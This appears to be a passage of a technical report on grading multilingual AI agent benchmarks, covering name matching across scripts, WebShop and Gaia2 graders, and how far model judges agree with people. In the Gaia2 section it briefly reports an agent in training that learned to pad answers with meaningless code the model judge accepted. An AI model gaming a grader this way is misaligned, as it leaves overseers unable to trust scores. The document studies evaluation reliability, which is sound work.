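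Qwen accepted few matches mostly because its threshold was too high. On 374 pairs in Malayalam, it accepted only 5.3% of the matches, yet it gave a matching pair a higher internal score than a non-matching pair about 92% of the time. Adding a constant to the model's score has the same effect as lowering the threshold. On 120 held-out pairs in Devanagari, this raised the share of matches it accepted from 5.8% to 80.8%, and the share of wrong pairs from 0.8% to 5.0%. Some of the gap between scripts remained because the model also ranked pairs slightly less well in Devanagari.

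Converting the names to Latin letters by program did not reliably help. Five automatic schemes reproduced the spelling people use for only 0.8% to 4.5% of names, so an exact match after conversion would reject nearly every correct name. The researchers did not report how far off the spellings were, which determines how many of these names a fuzzy match would have recovered.

In one of their control experiments, a simple classifier that used only spelling features, such as the number of shared letters and words, separated matching from non-matching pairs with an accuracy of 93.3%, averaged over the two kinds of pair. The accuracy fell to 79.6% when the researchers chose different-person pairs whose names were, as far as the data allowed, about as similar as those in the matching pairs. A tester who tunes a threshold on random pairs of different people will therefore overestimate how well it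 works. The sample has to include different people with similar names, in each script that the agents may use.

### WebShop and its translation

Shopping tests can afford to be more tolerant, since several products may satisfy a customer. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built an imitation online shop with 1.18 million products from Amazon and 12,087 written requests. An agent searches the shop, chooses options such as size and colour, and buys one item. Its reward, between 0 and 1, is:

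r = r_type × (matching attributes + matching options + price met) / (required attributes + required options + 1)

"Price met" is 1 if the item costs no more than the customer's limit and 0 otherwise. If a request names one attribute, one option and a price limit, an agent that gets only the option wrong scores 2/3.

The factor r_type is meant to catch products of the wrong kind, such as butter in place of plant-based meat when both are "cruelty-free". It depends on the overlap between the nouns and names in the two products' titles. *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) restates the rule as a score of 0 for no overlap, 0.1 for an overlap below 0.1, 0.5 for one of up to 0.2, and 1 for anything higher. The original formula also considers the products' categories, and the inequality in its 0.2 condition is reversed, apparently by mistake.

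An overlap just above 0.2 is a very low threshold for matching names. It suits this test because Yao and colleagues wanted any red shirt to earn full marks when the customer asked for a red shirt, even if the request was written with a particular shirt in mind.

The comparison of attributes is stricter, and it rejects some good purchases even in English. When the WebShop team rescored 100 purchases by its best human shoppers and gave credit for synonyms, the average rose from 81.5 to 89.9 out of 100. Automatic scoring had given no credit for "easy carry" as a match for "lightweight". The manual rules were mainly more lenient, so this check could find false negatives but hardly any false positives. A later revision, *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*, introduced a reward function that recognises synonyms and similar wording.

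*X-WebAgentBench* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) translates part of WebShop into 14 languages, with 200 requests in each. It uses WebShop's average reward as its score and describes no change to the reward rule or its cut-offs. Its setup instructions include a parser for English only and require the English shop to be running alongside the shop in any other language.

The products keep their Amazon ID numbers in every language, so the grader may look up the English record of whatever the agent bought and score that, in which case the translation does not affect the comparison. If the grader instead reads the translated titles, an English parser has to find the nouns in Hindi or Thai, and a cut-off of 0.2 would not be equally strict in every language. German, for instance, often uses one compound word where English uses two or three, so German titles have fewer words that can match. GPT-4o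 scored 41.3 in Arabic and 42.7 in French, so the rule evidently doesn't give zero to every title in another script, but these scores are consistent with both possibilities.

Mismatched strings can also cause problems before grading. Google Translate produced the requests and GPT-4 the product pages, so the customer and the shop may use different words for the same feature, and an agent that searches with the customer's words may miss the product. To click a button, the agent must also match its text exactly. Nearly a quarter of the errors that the team classified for GPT-3.5-turbo were clicks on a button that was not on the page. The team did not record how many of these clicks used a translation of a button that was on the page.

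### Two similar recipients

Some tasks test the ability to choose between similar things. *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese shopping test, gives each request a single right product among about 120 similar ones. GPT-5 averaged 59.5 out of 100 under WebShop's reward, but 36.6 when the parts of the score were multiplied, so that one unmet requirement lowered the whole score. It fully satisfied the request in only 32.7% of tasks. A small model also learned more when trained on the multiplied score than on WebShop's, especially about attributes and options.

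Even a high threshold can miss a wrong name. Suppose an agent has to send Rahul Sharma his payslip, and the contact list also contains Rahil Sharma. If the agent picks Rahil, it makes the mistake the task was written to detect, but a grader that compares the logged name with the reference at a threshold of 0.9 accepts the name.

These grading errors are easy to miss in the overall score. Suppose a test has 200 tasks, ten of which involve such a pair, and the agent picks the wrong person in four of those ten. If the grader passes all four, the total score is only two percentage points too high, but the measured error rate on the ten tasks is zero instead of 40%. A tester who checks the grader by reading 20 runs at random has about a 65% chance of seeing none of the four.

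### Matching against the whole contact list

The grader made this mistake because it compared the agent's string with only the expected name. If it compares the string with every entry on the contact list, "Rahil Sharma" matches Rahil's entry perfectly, and the run fails as it should. "Rahula Sharma" is still closest to Rahul's entry, so an agent that transliterated clumsily passes. The comparison also needs a threshold, because without one a name that is not on the list would be matched to the nearest contact.

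A tester can also require the best match to be clearly better than the next. *When Sheep Shop* (2018), a study of product ratings, used this rule to find the same beers on different websites. It kept a match only if the similarity was above a threshold and exceeded the second-best similarity by a set margin. The alcohol content and brewery location also had to match. Losing some true matches was acceptable because it only made the sample smaller.

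The size of the required gap matters when two contacts have similar names. "Rahula Sharma" scores 0.92 against Rahul's entry and 0.85 against Rahil's. The tool selects Rahul if the required gap is 0.05, but leaves the match undecided if it is 0.1. The larger gap would also reject a correctly typed "Rahul Sharma", which scores 1 for Rahul and 0.92 for Rahil. The tool should accept a single exact match first and use the fuzzy rule only if there is none. When the result is undecided, it can return both contacts with their addresses. The agent then has to use the context or ask the user, and the test can score what the agent does.

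Comparing spellings cannot distinguish between two contacts who are both called Rahul Sharma. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a test of matching people in historical sources on the Mongol world, makes the general point that transliteration can show whether two strings are plausibly the same name, but not whether they refer to the same person. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes compliance work moving towards the kind of context people use, such as where someone went to school. An agent test can supply such context by giving each contact an employer or a city and mentioning the intended contact's in the request.

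Once the lookup has found a person, the grader can ignore the name and check by exact match that the payslip went to the contact with the right ID number or email address. An agent that sent it to Rahil instead of Rahul then fails, however similar the names are. But if the agent asked for Rahul and a tolerant lookup tool returned Rahil's address, the agent will fail because of the tool's mistake, so the tester should log both the name the agent typed and the contact the tool returned.

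## Gaia2 in ten languages: fixed checks for some fields, a model judge for text

Gaia2, Meta's test of agents on a simulated smartphone, uses fixed checks to compare fields such as IDs and a model judge to compare text such as messages. An ID can show that the payslip went to the right Rahul, but not that the message sent with it made sense. *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot et al., 2026), by another team at Meta, translated much of the test into ten languages, adapted the judge, and estimated how much of the drop in scores after translation was due to the agents themselves.

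### How the grader compares actions

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone with 12 apps, including email, chat, contacts and a calendar. The apps offer 101 tools in total and hold the data of invented people. Human annotators wrote 800 tasks, one of which asks the agent to message the colleagues the user is meeting today and to order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes.

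The grader ignores tools that only read data, so an agent can search as often as it likes. It looks at write actions, which change something, such as sending an email or deleting a contact. It compares these with the shortest sequence that would complete the task:

1. It counts the agent's calls to each write tool. The counts have to equal those in the reference, though the agent may send the user an extra message.
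2. For each reference action, it looks for an unmatched agent action that used the same tool.
3. Fixed checks compare the fields that must be exact. If they pass, a model judge compares the text, with the user's task as context.
4. The grader checks that the agent did things in the right order where one action depends on another, and at the right time where the task sets one.
5. The run passes if every reference action has a match.

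τ-bench compares final databases instead. Froger and colleagues preferred actions because people can write and read them more easily than a list of differences between two databases. Comparing actions also separates an agent that enters an event wrongly and then corrects it from one that gets it right the first time, which can matter for safety. But it makes the grader strict about the route. An agent that sends the right text through the Messages app fails if the reference uses the Chats app. The test's authors therefore had to word each task so that only one set of write actions was right.

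The grader, which uses Llama 3.3 70B as its model judge, agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs, with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. When the same model judged each whole run from a list of criteria, it agreed on only 72%. Its precision was 0.53, so nearly half the runs it accepted were wrong. Fixed checks probably account for much of the difference, but the full grader also gives the model narrower questions.

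The model judge was still easier to exploit than the fixed checks. When Froger and colleagues used the grader to reward an agent during training, the agent learned to fill its answers with meaningless code, which the judge accepted. *ARE* (2025), an earlier paper on the same software, mentions the remedy, an additional check that the agent's messages make sense.

### Which field gets which check

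The documentation for the Agents Research Environments software, *Judge System for Scenario Validation*, lists the available checks and gives sample settings. The table combines these with examples from the papers. Its last column is an inference about what happens if the agent writes राहुल शर्मा where the reference has "Rahul Sharma".

| Field | Check | Effect of the Hindi spelling |
|---|---|---|
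| ID of the email being answered, recipient's address | Must be identical | None, because the field doesn't contain the name |
| Attendees of a calendar event | Fixed comparison of two lists, in any order | The check probably rejects it |
| Date, time, phone number, file path | Fixed comparison suited to the format | None |
| Subject and body of an email, text of a message, final answer | Model judge | The judge can accept it |
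| Number of calls to each write tool | Must be equal | None, unless a failed search leaves an action out |

The same spelling can therefore pass in an email and fail in a calendar entry. The attendee check has an optional list of strings to tolerate, so a tester could perhaps add the second spelling to it.

The model judge runs several separate checks on text, such as whether the content agrees with the reference, whether the signature has the user's name and whether the tone is suitable. The text must pass every check set for the tool. If the text is identical to the reference after normalisation, the grader doesn't call the model.

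One text check uses fixed strings to reject messages with unfilled placeholders, such as "[Your Name]", but all the patterns that Agents Research Environments lists are in English. A Hindi message that ends with "[आपका नाम]" would pass this check. The judge might still detect that the signature lacks the user's name, but if it didn't, the result would be a false positive that could not occur with the English placeholder.

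### One term table, and names left unchanged

Caciolai and colleagues translated four groups of 160 tasks each into French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin Chinese, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. In search tasks, the agent has to find a fact in the apps, and in execution tasks it has to make a series of changes. In adaptability tasks, something happens partway through, such as a friend proposing another time. In ambiguity tasks, the request is unclear or impossible, and the agent should say so.

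The language model Gemma 4 31B did the translation, leaving IDs and timestamps unchanged. It translated the contents of the apps first. The procedure then built a term table from the translated contents, with one translation for each entity that occurs in several places, much like BabelArena's list of canonical translations. Next, the model translated the tasks and reference actions with the relevant table entries in its prompt. Finally, the procedure searched for leftover English and replaced it with the translation in the table.

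Some tables had about a thousand entries, too many for the prompt, so the team kept the 200 shortest. They compared quality in Spanish and found almost no loss, but did not repeat the comparison in the other languages. Long entries, such as email subject lines, are the most likely to be dropped, and they have to match exactly when a task quotes them.

Unlike the BabelArena team, Caciolai and colleagues relied on the translator alone for most of the material. They tried adding a second model as a reviewer, but it changed fewer than 9% of the fields, mostly for style, and made no measurable difference. Some inconsistencies remained. For example, the Chinese version translated the property type "condo" as both 公寓 and 共管公寓, so an agent that filtered apartments by type could not find the right ones.

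The prompt that supplies the term table also instructs the model to keep "proper nouns, person names" and technical identifiers unchanged. So in the Hindi version, the contact name Helena Mueller should stay in Latin letters, even though the messages about her are in Hindi. This protects exact matches, as in BabelArena.

The instruction can also leave two scripts in one environment, because the model translates the apps in separate batches. It might keep "Helena Mueller" in the contact list, where the name stands alone, but write it in Devanagari inside a chat message, as a Hindi speaker might. Cities are proper nouns too, so a contact's address could contain "Berlin" while a Chinese message about the same city uses 柏林. The prompt may also contradict itself if the term table contains a translated name. Caciolai and colleagues do not trace any particular mismatch to this instruction, so the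 explanation is plausible but untested.

### Adapting the judge

The original prompt for comparing content contained only English examples. Caciolai and colleagues found that this could lead the judge to reject correct actions in other languages. They removed the examples and reworded the questions to suit any language. They also replaced Llama with GPT-OSS-120B, which needs much less computation per call. They report results for the translated runs only with the new prompts, so it is unclear how many wrong rejections the change prevented.

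The test of the new judge used English runs that people had already labelled, translated into the ten languages. It compared the judge's verdicts with the human labels on 153 runs where the judge could affect the result, which were those that had passed and those that had first failed on a question about text. Cohen's kappa was 0.971 in English and Mandarin, 0.957 in Japanese, 0.901 in Hindi and 0.886 in Turkish, the lowest. The judge disagreed with the human label on two runs in English and about eight in Turkish.

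People who had read the English runs supplied the labels for every language. A disagreement therefore shows that translation changed the judge's verdict, which is what the team wanted to measure. But nobody who reads Turkish graded the Turkish text, and a translated English run doesn't contain the mistakes an agent makes when it works in Turkish, such as putting a name in the wrong script. The ten languages also exclude the languages with the least training text, for which earlier studies found model judges less reliable.

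Agreement was lower when the fixed checks were included, with a kappa of 0.73 for the whole grader across all 414 usable English runs. The published rates imply 47 disagreements, only two of them among the 153 runs that involved the judge. In the other 45, people passed a run that the grader failed, usually because of a fixed check. If the human labels are right, nearly all the grader's errors in English were false negatives.

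The labels may not be right, though. On the adaptability tasks, two people who read the same run agreed with a kappa of only 0.33. It is also unclear why Froger and colleagues found 98% agreement when the later team found 89%. Perhaps the earlier annotators recorded the verdict the grader was supposed to give, which would include its strictness about counts.

### Seven agents outside English

Each agent attempted every task three times. The main score counts a task as solved if any of the three runs passed.

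| Agent | English | Average of ten languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 |

The loss looks smaller when a model is allowed three attempts. Claude's gap was 14.0 points when scores were averaged over single runs, and 17.5 points when all three runs had to pass. Claude could still solve most of the tasks in other languages, but less consistently.

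Gemma was tested on its own translations, which might have given it an advantage. To check, the team had Qwen translate the same tasks. Both agents scored about four points lower on Qwen's translations, so translation quality affected the scores, but sharing a model family with the translator did not.

Caciolai and colleagues also recorded the first check each run failed. Claude's failure rate was 17.0 points higher outside English than in English. Mismatched counts of write actions accounted for 10.6 of these points and rejected text for 6.2. Failures on fixed checks of quantities and of sets, such as the attendees of a meeting, added less than 0.1 point each. GPT-5.4 and Kimi showed the same pattern.

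Mismatched names could have caused some of the count failures, even though these figures seem to suggest that they hardly mattered. The grader doesn't score searches, so if an agent looks for a contact in the wrong script, finds nobody and gives up, the grade shows only that a message is missing. The grader also checks counts first, so it never compares names in a run that fails the count check.

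### Dividing the gap among agent, translation and grader

To examine Claude's failures in more detail, the team had a model compare the records of a failed run with those of a successful English run of the same task. The model checked first for a technical breakdown, then for a translation defect, and then for a correct action that the grader had rejected. If it found none of these and the evidence was clear enough, it attributed the failure to the agent. When a bad translation had led the agent into a mistake, it attributed the failure to the translation.

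The results depended heavily on whether the agent had ever solved the task in that language:

| Failed runs | Translation | Grader | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent never solved the task in that language | 59% | 8% | 33% |
| Agent solved it in some runs | 12% | 13% | 75% |
| Both groups, weighted | 34.5% | 10.1% | 55.4% |

This makes sense, because a serious translation defect makes every attempt fail, while an agent's mistake may affect only one. The team sampled about four tasks of the first type and eight of the second for each language and group of tasks, then weighted the results by the actual number of failed runs. The published shares imply that the runs in the first row made up about 48% of the total, since 0.48 × 59% + 0.52 × 12% is about 34.5%. A sample of only the complete failures would have suggested that translation caused most failures.

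Allowing for sampling error, the agent's share is between 50% and 61%, and the grader's is between 7% and 14%. These figures exclude technical breakdowns, which affected 8.5% of runs.

Some translation defects were plain mistakes. One task asked about calendar events whose titles begin with "Research". The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions used a word for job titles, so the agent filtered by occupation and found nothing. Other failures are harder to attribute to the translation alone. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete "my contact from the US", but there were two. The English singular conflicts with there being two matches, and the agent asked which one the user meant. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian do not have to mark the singular, and in those versions the agent deleted both. The team blamed the translation, although a careful assistant might have asked before deleting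 two contacts.

Chance also affects the results. Claude did worse in the other language than in English in 1,798 of 6,056 task-language pairs, but it did better in 720. Some of the failures attributed to the agent would therefore probably have occurred if it had repeated the task in English. The percentages describe the causes of the failed runs, and the mix of causes behind the gap between languages may be slightly different.

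Caciolai and colleagues also estimate that translation made 6.4% of all the pairs unsolvable. They assume that a translation is sound if the agent solved the task at least once. This assumption is too generous, because they attribute 12% of the failures on tasks that the agent sometimes solved to translation. A defect can make a task harder without making it impossible, so the share of affected tasks must be higher than 6.4%.

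Five linguists checked the model's attributions in seven of the languages. They saw the task in both languages, the reference, the agent's answer and, if the judge had been used, its reasons. They confirmed 128 of the 140 cases they could decide, or 91.4%. In Japanese they confirmed only 15 of 22, mostly because they attributed failures to the translation where the model had attributed them to the agent.

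The check supports the overall division, but the linguists saw the model's attribution before confirming or rejecting it, which may have made them more likely to agree. They also did not see the full record of the run, so they could spot a mistranslated request but might not notice that the contact list and a chat message spelled the same name differently.

### Why the grader's share is a lower bound

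When it was unclear whether the grader or the translation was at fault, the model tended to attribute the error to the translation. Caciolai and colleagues therefore treat 10.1% as a lower bound on the grader's share and 34.5% as a slight overestimate of the translation's share. They consider the agent's share unaffected.

The count check gives reason to doubt that last point. In one Indonesian run, the agent had to save 13 apartments and saved one of them twice. The final list was correct, but the grader counted 14 calls and failed the run. In another task, the agent left a guest out of a calendar event, then deleted the event and created it again correctly, and that run also failed. The classification attributes such failures to the agent, even though Caciolai and colleagues describe them as largely artefacts of measurement. Attributing them to the grader instead would raise its share of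 failures and lower the agent's, but the paper doesn't report how many there were.

Whether they belong there depends on the action. Saving the same apartment twice changes nothing for the user, but deleting and recreating a meeting could send the guests confusing notifications. Froger and colleagues designed the grader to detect such corrections.

The model judge also made errors. In a Spanish run, it rejected an email for misspelling a guest's name as "Dupon", although the agent had correctly written "Dupont". In a Japanese task, it rejected two answers for giving an average price without the currency, but accepted a third with the same omission.

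An exact match would have avoided the first error, because a search of the email for "Dupont" would have found the name. A tester can use the same kind of search to check the judge: if the judge rejects a text because of a particular word, a program can look for that word and send the case to a person if it isn't there. For the currency case, the tester has to decide whether the unit is required and include that decision in the judge's instructions.

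### Names the agent had seen in two scripts

Scores were generally lowest in Chinese, Hindi and Japanese, although all three have plenty of training text. To find out why, Caciolai and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 look for script problems in Claude Opus 4.7's runs on 939 tasks in these languages. It found 88 failures that involved script, about 9% of the tasks.

Most often, the agent searched or filtered for a name or other term in the wrong form, for example in Chinese characters when the data was in Latin letters. In many cases, it had mentioned both forms in its reasoning but tried only one. This differs from the weakness in *Lost in Execution*, where the agent could not see which strings the tool would accept.

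The analysis attributes 35 of the failures to the agent alone. In the other 53, the data was inconsistent and the agent handled it badly. Caciolai and colleagues hold the agent responsible for those too, because they expect a capable model to try the second form when the first finds nothing. The grader's rules are consistent with this view, since they don't penalize an extra search.

They estimate conservatively that this carelessness lowered scores by about 2 points, or half the gap between these three languages and those written in Latin letters. The drop is much smaller than 9 points, probably because a task counts as solved if any of three runs passes. Claude's published scores average 71.2% in the three languages and 74.7% in the other seven, so 2 points is about half the difference. But German and Italian scored 71.4% each, no better than Chinese, which suggests that script is only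 one of several causes.

The origin of the inconsistent data is less clear. The team reports no transliteration errors from the translation and considers all these tasks solvable. But the original environment was in English, so any mixture of scripts must have arisen when the team translated some text and left the rest alone. Each of those decisions may have been reasonable, but the agent failed to handle the resulting mixture.

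Caciolai and colleagues expect real data to be at least as inconsistent. That may be true of some customer lists, but a Chinese user's phone would contain mostly Chinese names, written in characters. The 88 failures are good evidence that the agent doesn't reliably try a second spelling, but the 2 points are weaker evidence of how much this would hurt the agent's performance in practice, because the translation procedure determined how often the scripts were mixed.

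The human check did not cover these 88 labels. As in the joint test, the researchers do not report rerunning the failed tasks with tools that accept both forms of a name.

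## How far model judges agree with people in different languages

The adapted Gaia2 judge agreed closely with human labels in every language, but it only had to compare pieces of text. Judges given broader tasks agree with people less, and in the AI safety institutes' joint test, disagreement was more than twice as high in some languages as in others.

### What the judge has to decide

To check for a semantic match, the tester usually gives the judge the task, the reference answer and the agent's output, and explains which differences to ignore. The judge returns a verdict. Suppose the task is to find out who approved an invoice, the reference answer is राहुल शर्मा and the agent answers "Rahul Sharma". The judge only has to decide whether the two names refer to the same person.

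Judging a whole trajectory is harder because the judge has to work out what the user wanted, which steps mattered and whether the tools' replies support what the agent says it did. The agent's final output is a poor guide to these things. *RealClawBench* (2026), a test based on real sessions between developers and agents, compared two model judges with human labels on whether a task was done. The judge that saw only the final output had a false-positive rate of 21.0% and a false-negative rate of 64.9%. The judge that saw the full evidence of the run had rates of 4.2% and 12.3%.

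Agreement also depends on the form of the evidence given to the judge. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on English and Korean websites and recorded screenshots of each run. When the judge worked directly from the screenshots, it agreed with people on 58% to 72% of runs, depending on the set-up and the length of the run. When it first described each screenshot in writing and then judged from those notes, agreement rose to 89% to 97%.

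A multilingual embedding model offers a cheaper comparison of meaning. It converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists even if they are in different languages. The usual score for two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity score is quick to compute and repeatable, but the tester has to choose a threshold, as with fuzzy matching. Texts that contradict each other can also score highly if they are on the same subject. "The meeting is on Monday" may be closer to "The meeting is on Tuesday" than to a correct but loosely worded translation. Unlike a similarity score, a model judge can be told that the day matters and the wording doesn't.

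### Short answers that exact matching rejects

Judges do fairly well on short answers. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents remember long tasks, a judge that saw the question, the reference and the answer agreed with people on 92.67% of 300 answers.

*When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much using a model judge changes scores in ten languages. Six models answered 898 questions about people, places and other entities from memory. They had no tools, so this was not an agent test, but grading it raised the same problem with names. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer referred to the same entity as any of the listed reference answers. It was prompted to allow for differences such as script variations, honorifics, transliterations and common synonyms.

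| Language | Average accuracy according to the judge | Points above exact match |
|---|---|---|
| English | 46.8% | 3.5 |
| German | 43.6% | 3.5 |
| French | 42.7% | 4.0 |
| Turkish | 36.1% | 5.0 |
| Chinese | 28.2% | 5.3 |
| Japanese | 27.6% | 5.4 |
| Afrikaans | 39.1% | 6.5 |
| Bengali | 21.1% | 6.6 |
| Swahili | 31.0% | 7.3 |
| Icelandic | 30.7% | 8.1 |

The differences are larger as a share of accepted answers, because the models answered fewer questions correctly in most of the lower rows. Exact matching would have rejected about one in 13 of the answers the judge accepted in English, about a quarter in Icelandic and nearly a third in Bengali. It would also have widened the gap between English and Icelandic from 16 points to almost 21.

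Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences to spelling variants, transliteration and inflection, which changes the ending of a name according to its role in the sentence. They expect these to matter most in languages with many word forms or less standardised spelling, such as Icelandic and Bengali. This explains only part of the pattern, because Turkish has many word forms but a smaller difference than Afrikaans, which has few. Much of the Afrikaans average comes from one model, Aya-Expanse-8B, whose score rose by 12.7 points. The judge could also accept a name in the wrong language, so part of that rise may come from answers the model gave in a related language.

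People verified the translated questions, but Zhao and colleagues report no human check of the judge's verdicts, so it is unknown whether the extra acceptances were right. The judge's prompt also left out the questions, so the judge could only compare the names. If the reference is "Johann Strauss II" and a model answers "Johann Strauss", a lenient judge may accept the answer even if it referred to the composer's father. Gemini was both the judge and one of the six models tested. Its score rose by 4.8 points on average, less than the overall average of 5.5, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured its own answers.

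In Icelandic, the difference comes to about 73 answers per model, which a bilingual reader could have checked in an afternoon.

### Whole runs in nine languages

The judges in the joint test had to decide whether an agent had behaved safely. Model C, a large closed model, disagreed with people about pass or fail on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language. Model D was smaller, and its developer claims support only for English. It disagreed on 23% to 41%. Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili had the highest rates for most types of task, according to Seah and colleagues. Among the figures that the national teams reported separately, English, French and Korean had the lowest:

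| Language | Fraud, Model C | Fraud, Model D | Leaks, Model C | Leaks, Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 16% | 20% | 34% |
| French | 10% | 14% | 20% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 16% | 25% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 44% | 25% | 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% | 38% | 45% | 45% |
| Mandarin | 34% | 45% | 52% | 65% |

The Mandarin figures don't fit the overall ranges, apparently because the Australian team counted runs that people had marked "not applicable", which the official rate leaves out. In Telugu, both judges disagreed with people on 35% to 40% of tasks.

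In one case, a judge, Model D, applied different standards in English and Telugu. A user asked the agents to pose as a sales agent and give a customer a payment code. The human annotators judged that both agents fully carried out the harmful request in both languages, but Model D marked the English run as a fail and the Telugu run as a pass.

The judges were generally more lenient than people, except in Mandarin, where both were stricter. But an overall comparison can hide opposite errors on different types of task. The Japanese team compared one judge's pass rates with its annotators' for each type. In the English runs, when the user asked for something harmful, the judge passed one agent in 66% of runs and the annotators passed it in 49%. When the user was harmless but a tool returned an attacker's instruction, the judge passed the same agent in only 26% of runs and the annotators passed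 it in 66%. The Japanese runs showed the same reversal.

Agreement also depends on which agent the judge is assessing. On the Kiswahili fraud tasks, Model D's verdicts differed from people's on 22% of Model A's runs and 53% of Model B's. The Kenyan team found that Model B's responses were more often incomplete or ambiguous. A judge validated on one agent may therefore do much worse on another in the same language.

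Most of the disagreements Seah and colleagues describe were about whether a request was malicious or whether partial compliance counted as a failure. Few involved names in two scripts. A judge could be unreliable on those two questions in Hindi and still recognise that राहुल शर्मा is Rahul Sharma, so the rates are a poor estimate of how often it would get a name wrong.

Agreement is sometimes higher in another language than in English. Nam and colleagues had people label 126 runs, and their three judges agreed with those labels on 92% to 95% of the Korean runs and 84% to 90% of the English ones. The tasks and websites differed between the languages, so this is not evidence that the judges read Korean better. The sample was also small, and for the main judge the gap amounts to five runs.

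### Checking a judge in each language

Many researchers use model judges in languages where nobody has checked them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) examined 33 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with people or known answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. For example, one team built a judge for conversations in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers had no such comparison, and three of those used the judge on languages with little training data.

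*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tries to test judges without human labels. It damages a good answer by cutting off the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, removing names or padding it with repetition. The judge then has to choose between the original and the damaged version. It sees each pair twice, in opposite orders, to check whether its choice depends on position.

KC tested one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, on ten answers per language. Testing each answer with five kinds of damage, at two levels of severity and in two orders, gave 200 verdicts per language.

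| Language | Accuracy | Same choice in both orders | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.815 | 0.630 | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.714 |
| Arabic | 0.770 | 0.640 | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 0.660 | 0.480 | 0.550 |

The reliability score combines accuracy and consistency, then lowers the result if the judge favours one position:

R = (0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × consistency) × (1 − 0.8 × |position bias|)

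A further factor penalises judges that choose the padded answer more than half the time, but it had no effect because this judge never chose the padded answer more than a quarter of the time. KC argues that accuracy understates the weakness in Swahili and puts the drop in reliability from Hindi at 23 points. The table shows a drop of 16 points, which is 23% of the Hindi score. Accuracy fell by 17.5 points, so the combined score adds little here. Consistency is more informative, because the judge changed its choice on more than half of the Swahili pairs when the order of the answers changed.

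The good Hindi result deserves some caution. The program that removes names looks for capital letters and similar signs, and neither Hindi nor Arabic has capitals. If the program finds nothing to remove, the judge has to choose between two identical texts. The same kind of damage may therefore produce pairs that are easier to judge in some languages than in others, and ten answers are too few for such differences to average out.

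BabelJudge also includes nine ways to damage an agent's trajectory, such as changing an argument or inserting a call to a nonexistent tool, but KC reports no results for them. For translated tests, it would be useful to add harmless changes too, such as writing the recipient's name in the other script where the tool accepts both. If a judge marked the run down for such a change, that would be a false negative.

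Another test, which needs no human labels, gives a judge the same item in several languages and checks whether its verdict changes. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) ran this test on five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Agreement across 25 languages was low, with an average kappa of about 0.3. Neither larger models nor multilingual training clearly improved consistency. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current judges may be more consistent. Even a consistent judge could make the same mistake in every language.

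Doğruöz and colleagues recommend validating a judge in each language, having people evaluate at least a sample, and recording who those people are and how well they know the language. They also recommend considering culture and subject matter as well as language, and keeping older measures alongside the judge. One reason to keep them is that a judge may rely on its own knowledge and ignore the reference.

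For short answers, the older measure can be an exact match. Having a person read the answers where the judge and the exact match disagree focuses most of the effort on likely errors. An answer that only the judge accepts may be a spelling variant or a false positive, while one that only the exact match accepts suggests a fault in the judge. The person would still miss errors that both methods make, so the sample should also include some answers where the two methods agree.

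### What went wrong in WebArena, in English

WebArena is an English-language test in which agents carry out 812 tasks on copies of a shop, a forum and other websites. Its grader checks some answers for an exact match, others for required phrases, and a third group with a model judge, which WebArena calls a "fuzzy match". Each method has caused errors even without translation.

Looking for a required phrase can produce false positives, because an agent that lists every product in the shop will include the right one. It can also produce false negatives. *AgentOccam* (2024) points out that in one task, where the agent had to post a meeting notice, the grader rejected "December 15th" because it looked for "Dec 15th". Some exact-match tasks contained typos that the agent had to reproduce, although a capable model tends to correct them.

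*Surfer 2* (2025), a paper about an agent that operates computers, counts 176 tasks with required phrases and 45 with exact matches. The team used model judges for both, to reject wrong answers that contained the required phrase and to accept harmless differences in wording. With this change and no repairs to the tasks, its agent scored 67.4%, higher than any previous result. Part of that lead may come from the grading, because the earlier agents were graded differently.

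*WebArena Verified* instead removed the model judge, according to ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*. The team also audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced the phrase search with comparisons suited to each type of value. The agent must fill in a form stating what kind of task it performed, whether it succeeded and which data it found. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, fixed fields reduce false negatives from misread answers, and checking the type of task as well as the result reduces false positives. With one agent, the new version had about 11% fewer false negatives.

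The form would partly suit a translated test, because a code such as NOT_FOUND_ERROR can stay the same in every language, while a phrase such as "no such customer" needs a translation that the grader recognises. But the field for retrieved data can still contain names, and comparing "Rahul Sharma" with राहुल शर्मा would need another rule.

*WebChoreArena* (2025), a harder test in the same style, uses a model judge for only 24 of its 532 tasks. People checked the judge's verdicts on three agents and agreed with 70 of 72. In the other two, the reference answer used a product's official name and the agent's answer used a different name. Product names are among the strings most likely to vary in a translated test, so the judge may agree with people less often there.

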